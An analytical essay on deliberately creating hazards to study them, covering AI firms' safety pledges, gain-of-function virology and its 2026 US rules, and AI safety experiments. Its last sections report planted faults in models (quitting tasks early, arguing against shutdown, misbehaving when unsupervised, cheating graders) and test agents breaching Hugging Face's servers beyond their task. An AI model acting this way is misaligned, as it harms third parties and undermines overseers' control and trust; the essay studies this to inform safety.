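Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to the papers would probably have voted against leaking them. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend people who act alone. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons. The historical objection is also weaker for dangerous experiments than for leaks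 and unpopular ideas, because people can reject a bad idea after hearing it but can't recall a virus after it has been released.

### How company policies treat rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a version of this argument, in a clause quoted in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). If another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability, OpenAI may change the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

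OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, and the conditions in its clause help. Requiring confirmation is much better than relying on a guess, as Compton did about Germany. If two companies adopted the clause, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But if a third developer had almost no safeguards, both could lower theirs to just above its level. A second dangerous model would also give criminals another system to exploit, so a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's release harmless.

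Coggins and colleagues object that the clause lets OpenAI respond to competition by tolerating more danger, but never less. They add that the company's chief executive can overrule its safety advisers, so someone with a commercial interest judges whether the conditions are met. They think the clause supports the view that AI developers will race to the bottom unless outsiders regulate them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

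Anthropic's general defence is that a careful developer does more good by staying at the front of the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that if careful developers refused to build AI, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would control it. He also calls moving too fast reckless, and describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially.

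A pledge to pause only when clearly ahead makes some sense, because a developer well ahead of its rivals can stop without losing its position. But the pledge does not apply when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. If every leading company had the same policy and none was clearly ahead, none would have to pause. Each company would also have to judge its own lead, with the same incentive Compton had in 1942 to see a threat.

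### Attempts to slow down together

If companies slowed down together, none would have to fear falling behind. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for such a slowdown in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, whereas the models of 2023 had been too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

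Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, who could check whether companies kept their promises. He also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and for their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

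Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Devor, in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, cites a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but worried that competitors wouldn't coordinate. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the one at Hugging Face.

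In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it. In his essay, Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement that preserves everyone's position would benefit the leader most, even if the leader's concern is genuine.

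Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead, which would undermine Trump's reason for refusing. Keeping advanced chips out of China, which Amodei supports, could lengthen that lead and give American companies more time. But it also makes an agreement with China harder to reach, since Chinese state media have already described his plan as an attempt to hold the country back.

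On 30 November, Amodei published more detailed proposals for American law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compulsory rules because a single company that ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile slowdown, there would be a 67% chance that at least one refused to join.

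Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead proposed a law to ban superintelligence. An American ban would stop American companies from citing one another as a reason to build it, but they could still cite foreign rivals unless other countries passed similar laws.

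Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a company can slow down without waiting for an agreement. Its other voluntary measure was more modest. According to a Reuters comparison relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei wanted the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed for everybody. Competition may not explain the whole difference, because Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments.

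## Making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them

Researchers sometimes create a hazard so that they can study it before nature or an enemy produces it. Virologists do this when they make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. This is the disputed part of gain-of-function research, which is any work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most gain-of-function research endangers nobody. Officials have used several names for the dangerous kind, including "gain-of-function research of concern", according to a report on federal oversight by the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 2026).

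### The bird-flu experiments of 2011

The H5N1 flu virus mainly infects birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass easily from person to person. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and pass on flu much as people do. Nobody knows whether either version would have spread among people.

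An accident with such a virus might start a pandemic, and the published details might help someone make a weapon. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out some of the details. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers that year. Flu researchers had meanwhile voluntarily paused such work so that people could discuss it. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the pause lasted until January 2013.

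The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both experiments. Its leaders defended them in a newspaper article, "A flu risk worth taking", before either paper was out. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a persistent opponent of this research, complains in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis beforehand, and that the article discouraged other virologists from giving an opinion. He is right that a defence by the agency that paid for the work could not replace an independent comparison of the risks and benefits.

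### What the experiments were supposed to achieve

According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, many virologists have long argued that such experiments provide invaluable knowledge for preparing for pandemics. Supporters of the bird-flu work promised that it would improve surveillance and vaccines and provide a warning.

If scientists knew which genetic changes let H5N1 spread between mammals, they could look for those changes in samples from farms and wild birds. Health agencies added the changes found in the experiments to the list they watch for. But the list helps only if someone collects a sample in time, the changes have the same effect in a different strain, and the authorities act on the result. In 2024 vets found H5N1 in American dairy cattle, where it had probably been spreading for months. More testing of sick animals would have found it sooner,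 without anyone making a new virus.

Safer research could also have supplied part of the list. Scientists can compare viruses from birds with those from infected people, or study a single viral protein outside a working virus. The main scientific advantage of the ferret experiments was that they were more likely than these methods to show whether a combination of changes lets a whole virus spread.

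Wain-Hobson points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. This is evidence against any claim that the research could show which virus would come next. It is weaker evidence about whether the research would help against H5N1, which hasn't yet caused a pandemic.

The experiments probably added little to vaccine development. The US had licensed an H5N1 vaccine in 2007, four years before them. Vaccine makers mainly need to know how the immune system recognizes the surface of a circulating strain, and they can learn that without making the strain more transmissible. The experiments could still help them choose which strain to prepare for, but only if surveillance finds that strain.

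The best of the three arguments for the experiments was that they served as a warning. Some scientists had doubted that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the experiments gave strong evidence that it could, more directly than any study of existing viruses could have. But a warning saves lives only if it changes what people do, and governments had already been stockpiling flu drugs and vaccines for years. A tenth experiment showing the same thing would also be worth much less than the first, while the danger of an accident would be just as great.

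### Two estimates of the risk

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of such work in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then spreads around the world and by the number of people it would kill.

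For laboratory infections, they used US records showing four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, where one laboratory-year is one high-security laboratory operating for a year. This gives a 0.2% chance per laboratory-year. Models of flu outbreaks suggested that a single infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an epidemic that nobody could contain. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year was therefore between

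0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

and

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The range is wide because the toll depends heavily on how far the virus spreads and how deadly it is. In a world of seven billion people, a virus that infects a quarter of the population and kills 1% of those infected would cause nearly 20 million deaths. One that infects a third and kills 60%, roughly the recorded death rate from H5N1, would cause about 1.4 billion.

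Fouchier replied in 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that average figures from American laboratories didn't apply to his own. His staff were vaccinated and handled infected animals in sealed cabinets, and the laboratory had antiviral drugs and a quarantine plan in case someone became infected. He lowered the estimated risk for each precaution and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

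The table applies both estimates to a mild and a severe pandemic.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pandemic per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected deaths if it kills 20 million | 2,000 | 20,000 | Under 0.001 |
| Expected deaths if it kills 1.4 billion | 140,000 | 1.4 million | About 0.04 at most |

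Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the chance that someone becomes infected and the virus gets out, for which the two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. The severity of the pandemic changes the result only 70-fold. Even with 1.4 billion deaths, Fouchier's probability gives far less than one expected death a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby had only four infections to work from, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year. This tenfold range is tiny compared with the gap.

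Fouchier was right that a laboratory with better precautions should be safer than average. But his precautions may not fail independently. A worker who ignores the rules about sealed equipment may also fail to report a fever, and a badly managed laboratory may neglect training, maintenance and quarantine. His figure also makes almost no allowance for an error in his argument. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance that his reasoning fails and the low American figure applies instead, the risk would be more than 3,000 times higher than he estimated.

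His figure is therefore much less believable than even a rough figure based on actual infections. A sensible estimate for his laboratory would start from the average rate and then reduce it for each precaution, using evidence from past accidents of how much that precaution helps.

### How much benefit would be enough?

Anthony Fauci, who led the part of NIH that funds research on infectious diseases, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than from such an experiment, and that scientists therefore needed to stay ahead of the threat. But a large natural risk doesn't justify adding a smaller one unless the experiment reduces the natural risk by more than the risk it adds.

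Suppose nature has a 1% chance each year of producing a flu pandemic as deadly as one from the laboratory. To offset the risk it creates, a year of the research would have to cut that 1% to 0.99% on Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate, or to 0.9% on their high estimate. On Fouchier's estimate, a reduction of three billionths of the natural risk would be enough, so almost any useful finding would justify the work. If the findings remained useful for ten years, the reduction needed each year would be a tenth as large.

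Even a cut from 1% to 0.99% would require one laboratory's findings to prevent one natural pandemic in 100, which is a lot to expect. A wide surveillance programme might achieve that, but the ferret experiments would account for only part of its success.

### The Gryphon assessment

NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits of this research in 2015 and 2016. Its report of more than 1,000 pages didn't settle the dispute.

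Gryphon could estimate relative risks by comparing modified viruses with natural ones. Its analysts modelled how an outbreak would change if a virus spread more easily, killed more of the people it infected or resisted a vaccine. This helped them identify the few kinds of experiment that would make an accident much worse. Gryphon couldn't reliably estimate how often accidents happen, because laboratories lacked complete records of them and there was little data on human error.

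Knowing the relative risk of an experiment isn't enough to decide whether to run it. If a modified virus is ten times as dangerous as the original, the expected deaths from working with it might be ten or 10,000, depending on the risk of working with the original, which nobody knows.

Gryphon described the benefits in words and asked whether other methods could provide them, but didn't measure them in the same units as the harms. Wain-Hobson says Gryphon dealt mainly with biological risks and never weighed them against the supposed benefits. He is too dismissive of the work on alternatives, which is needed to judge what benefits the risky experiments offer that other methods don't. But he is right that Gryphon gave the government no net result, so the officials who wrote the rules had to weigh the harms and benefits themselves.

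### American rules up to 2025

The first rules came soon after the experiments. In February 2013, the U.S. government set new requirements for funding work with H5N1 and 14 other dangerous agents (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013, *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*).

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding new experiments likely to make flu or the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more dangerous in mammals. It also asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a framework for reviewing such experiments before paying for them. Klotz and Koblentz thought the framework's principles for assessing risks and benefits were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

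Flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier were among the first the department approved under this framework. The department didn't publish the reviewers' names or reasoning, so outsiders couldn't tell how they had weighed the risks. Scientists interviewed for Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) also criticized the system, calling it slow, opaque and restrictive, and said changing policies had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk studies.

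In May 2024 the government announced rules that were broader than the existing ones but narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new rules combined those for dual-use research with those for pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Under NIH's version, a researcher who suspected that a project qualified had to work with a review group at their institution to classify it. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would get little detail about risky projects.

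The 2024 rules barely came into use. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asked for a new policy. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order replaced NIH's version of the 2024 rules and that the agency would accept no new applications for such work. In June, according to guidance from the University of Maine, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others until the new policy was in place.

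The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies. The White House then missed its September 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

### The policy of July 2026

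The new rules are the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. They ban federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results. These include making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

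A project that only might produce one of these results is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government may fund it after a review.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the proposal falls into either class, and confirm the answer in writing | Lead researcher |
| Write an initial risk-benefit analysis if it might | Lead researcher and a review group at the institution |
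| Certify that the application is accurate | A contact person appointed by the institution |
| Look for dangerous projects that researchers failed to identify | Funding agency |
| Write the full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks | Lead researcher and the institution's review group |
| Recommend whether to fund the project, normally within 90 days | One independent review body for the whole government |
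| Make the funding decision | Funding agency |
| Check at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan | The institution's review group |

The person who wants to run the experiment classifies it and helps write the case for it, so proposers' usual optimism can affect the assessment from the start. The institution's review group must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest with the project, but they may work for a university that would receive the grant. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require it.

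The independent body provides a stronger check. Its members will include officials and specialists in fields such as biosafety, ethics, public health and national security. The government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, an improvement on 2017, when the reviewers were anonymous. The body must also report on its recommendations each year, leaving out sensitive information. But it will rely heavily on an assessment written by the applicant's side, and the policy doesn't specify whether an agency may fund a project against the body's advice.

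A researcher could avoid the independent review by declaring that a project isn't dangerous. The funding agency is supposed to catch mistakes, and the independent body may audit up to 25% of these negative declarations each year. Even if it audited the full 25% at random, a wrongly classified project would have a 75% chance of escaping audit that year. The policy sets no minimum, so that chance could be much higher.

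An institution that breaks the policy's rules may lose its current federal funding at once and be ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could lead to a lawsuit. Researchers may be penalised even for failing to recognise and report a dangerous result they hadn't expected.

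If a project turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the lead researcher must halt it immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This is a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for halting an experiment. It's useful because a team that has just had a surprising result may be the least willing to stop. But the rule relies on that same team to recognise that the condition has been met and to report it honestly, even though doing so could end its project.

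### Can the benefits rescue a banned experiment?

The policy's opening section says that the benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". A table in the policy marks dangerous gain-of-function research as "Prohibited". This looks like a decision to stop weighing the benefits and risks of individual projects in the banned class.

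Yet a footnote to the definition says that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm to society. The footnote appears twice, so it's unlikely to be left over from an earlier draft.

The ban can be read in two ways. Officials may have already weighed the benefits against the risks when they wrote it, in which case a promised vaccine can't exempt a project that meets the definition. Or reviewers may have to weigh the benefits when they decide whether a project could cause serious enough harm to meet the definition. On the second reading, a speculative claim of success could move a project out of the banned class.

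Suppose a study tests whether a flu virus could evolve to escape a new vaccine. The study might disrupt the vaccine's protection, which is one of the seven results, but it might also help the manufacturer design a better vaccine. Under the strict reading, the study is banned if the virus could seriously harm society, while under the flexible reading, reviewers can consider the better vaccine first. The U.S. Government policy also includes a commitment not to prohibit the development of essential medical countermeasures. This somewhat supports the flexible reading, but the policy has no method for weighing countermeasures against the possible harm.

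The footnote mentions only countermeasures, so an experiment's value purely as a warning doesn't count under it, though that was the strongest argument for the 2011 experiments. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson takes the policy to prohibit experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. This seems right on either reading, unless the researchers could show a route to a vaccine or drug.

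The boundary between banned and reviewable work is also unclear. Banned research has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven results, while reviewable research "could potentially" produce one. Although the policy excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, it gives no probabilities. If an experiment had a 2% chance of making a virus more transmissible, one reviewer might call that substantial and another might not. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, transparent criteria for the banned class. Even an imperfect numerical limit would help researchers know in advance how their work would be classified.

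### Designing pathogens on a computer

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even the use of software to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. A White House office will convene officials from several agencies to monitor how AI and biology are developing together.

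One reason to draw the line there is that a design can't infect anyone, and the same software may help to design medicines. But people can share a design more easily than a virus, and someone outside the American grant system could build it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other technology leaders had recently warned that AI might weaken the knowledge barriers that keep people from obtaining biological weapons. They asked for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

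Screening orders for synthetic DNA could stop some dangerous designs from becoming real organisms. On 13 November 2026, NIH issued guidance that requires the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The researchers have until July 2027 to comply, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers. The requirement protects less against people with no federal grant, for whom the technology leaders' proposed law would matter more.

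### Virologists' objections and supporters' replies

Scientists disagree about the new policy even when they agree that the old rules were too weak. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said that agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought the policy's purpose was to discourage all kinds of research into infectious diseases.

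The penalties make plausible Gronvall's fear that scientists will be discouraged from doing research, whatever the government intended. A researcher who labels a safe project as dangerous loses some months to a review, but labeling a dangerous project as safe may cost their institution five years of funding. With a vague definition, many researchers will choose the review or avoid the subject.

The suspensions of 2025 show how broadly restrictions can apply. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. A drug-resistant strain could still do great harm, but it would be much less likely than a new flu virus to cause a sudden global epidemic. If reviewers carefully apply the requirement that harm to society be serious, many of these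 projects should be able to continue.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that shutting down the categories of research covered by the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should instead invest in facilities and training to make the research safe. Better facilities would reduce the risk. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, halving the rate of laboratory infections halves the expected deaths. But for a virus as dangerous as they feared, half the risk might still be too much, and safer laboratories don't stop someone from misusing published results.

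Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) what specific gap another oversight committee would fill. One answer is that the earlier rules relied on lists of known pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026), which can miss new or unexpected ones. The new policy is instead based on what the research might cause. But predicting consequences may take weeks and several specialists, while a researcher can check a list in a minute.

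NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defends the policy on the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he also asks scientists to evaluate the benefits and risks of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk classes. The advantage of banning a category, rather than weighing each experiment, is that researchers can't get around the ban with a hopeful estimate. But a ban will sometimes stop an experiment whose benefits would have outweighed its risks.

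In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson answers the claim that the ban will leave the country unprepared. He distinguishes natural pathogens, which he thinks scientists have a duty to study, from those that scientists have made more dangerous. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, for example, scientists could reassure the public because they had studied the natural virus and knew that it did not spread easily between people. He challenges his opponents to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than the ordinary kind, helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine.

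After 15 years, this is a fair challenge. If no one can name a case, that is a reason to lower the estimated chance of success, and supporters can't keep using the same estimate indefinitely while the expected vaccines and drugs fail to appear. It wouldn't prove that the research is useless, because there have been few such experiments and some of their benefits may come only in a future pandemic.

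### What has taken effect

The ban as written is stricter than the system that exists to apply it. The government gave itself 90 days from 20 July to set up the independent review body, and gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, because its opening section allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous to stay paused until the guidance is out and the review system is running. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes, described the flagged projects as paused and showed no NIH guidance for the policy. The list included other NIH notices from that month, so the guidance had probably not appeared, although a university's list isn't proof.

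While the delay continues, researchers whose projects would pass the review can't proceed, just like those whose work the policy bans. A tuberculosis team, for example, can't show that its experiment is safe enough until someone is in place to review it. Privately funded teams don't have to wait, because the government would need a new law to stop their work, and the policy only asks officials to explore one.

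## Building and testing dangerous AI systems for the sake of safety

AI researchers also create hazards in order to study them, much as virologists did in the bird-flu experiments. Three kinds of experiment are common:

- Researchers train a model to misbehave, so that they can study a fault whose cause they know and practise finding and removing it.
- They test a model with its safeguards reduced, to learn the most it can do and decide what protection it needs before release.
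- They measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task, usually with a harmless task as a stand-in, to learn whether high test scores mean real danger.

All three are likely to produce knowledge, but whether it prevents any harm depends on what developers and governments do with it.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers call a deliberately flawed model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. A fault that arises by accident is hard to study, because nobody knows which answers it will affect. If researchers plant the fault themselves, they know where to look and can count how often it appears.

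*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used model organisms, which are models deliberately given faults, to test whether methods that train a model to behave more consistently suppress its faults or strengthen them. The researchers produced models with four kinds of fault. Some had harmful tendencies that spread well beyond the examples they had learned from. Others relied on misleading shortcuts in their training data, or had learned five ways to cheat, such as choosing a lenient grader. The last group agreed with users' wrong answers, having been trained only on examples in which the user was right and the model agreed.

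For each fault, the researchers chose a set of prompts and scored each answer 1 if it showed the fault and 0 if it didn't. The average score is the fault rate, so a rise from, say, 20% to 30% after consistency training would mean the training had made the fault worse. The study found that consistency training can entrench misalignment, so a developer who used it on a model with an unnoticed fault might do harm while trying to improve it.

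*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar problem with common repairs, which can hide a planted fault. The model then behaves well in ordinary tests but badly when something in the prompt triggers the old behaviour. A developer who ran only those tests would think the repair had worked.

This research doesn't usually need a powerful model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) planted five faults in copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. One copy stopped work after finishing 25% to 60% of a task, and another argued against shutting AI systems down. The faults appeared only when the model's instructions suggested that nobody was supervising it closely. The researchers paired each flawed copy with a control trained on the same questions but with good answers, to separate the effects of the fault from those of the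 extra training. A small model that flatters people or leaves its work unfinished poses almost no danger to outsiders.

Critics object that a planted fault is weak evidence about what will happen by accident. Researchers who try hard enough can make a model turn on its supervisor, but that doesn't show that a developer trying to prevent this would get the same result. Supporters reply that if a weak model behaves well for a long time and then overrides a weak supervisor, people will at least learn not to rely on a good record. They add that the experiment gives researchers something to test their detection methods on. This is a good defence of using model organisms for practice. It gives less support to forecasts, because researchers can't learn much about how often a fault arises naturally from how often it appears when they plant it.

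The balance of risk and benefit changes if researchers plant the same faults in a frontier model. The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* required more than a small public model, and OpenAI let the researchers train models without the usual safety filters. The case for such access depends on whether experiments on a small model would have produced the same result.

### From toxic molecules to a trial with novices

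In 2022, researchers showed that a model built to design medicines could also propose poisons. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, recall that the model listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some known and others new, in only hours. The benefit was a warning to people who had thought of the software only as a medical tool. Like the warning from the ferret experiments, it was most useful the first time. The list didn't show how much the software would help a real poisoner, who would still have to make one of the substances.

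To answer that question, researchers compare people who have AI with people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call the difference "harmful capability uplift" and measure it as

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If 10% of people succeed at a task with ordinary internet access and 20% succeed when they also have AI, U is 2. If nobody can succeed without AI but some people can with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as the most serious warning. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the people contribute anything.

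Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safe task that requires similar skills. Results on the safe task may not predict results on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether they predict results on other, similar tasks. They also criticise earlier studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. Because overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, they want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold improvement.

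Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they didn't involve a dangerous pathogen. The researchers randomly assigned participants access to either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests). The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

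Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). U was therefore about 0.8, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference could still be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

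The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But with a fivefold effect, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished, and only four did. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a very large benefit from those models for people like the participants.

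The trial doesn't show that today's models are safe. The newest model it tested came out in August 2025, and later ones make fewer mistakes. The volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

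AI seems to help more with work on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also mention a later analysis, according to which laboratory trials understate the danger because practical skill is less of an obstacle than people think. Only a new trial with current models could settle this, but those models would probably also be out of date by the time it finished.

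As an experiment, though, the trial was a good example of how to limit risk. An ethics board approved it, the volunteers gave written consent, and a separate board of biosecurity, virology and security experts considered the dangers of publication before allowing it. That board wasn't wholly independent, since two of the trial's funders each had a seat and one of those funders, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies. But the researchers didn't have to put people outside the laboratory at risk to get their answer.

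### Cyber tests that reached real organisations

In a typical cyber test, developers put an AI agent in a simulated computer network and ask it to find a hidden piece of data. They also turn off the classifiers that block hacking in the public product. In 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked unrelated organisations.

OpenAI's July test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to know the models' full ability so it could design safeguards for their release. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained login credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to discover its own role.

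OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the trouble to tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group. When the agents got stuck, they looked for answers on other people's systems. Many kept going even after they had an answer that OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted, because they had read online about a stricter version of the scoring. Part of the attack therefore couldn't have improved the test result.

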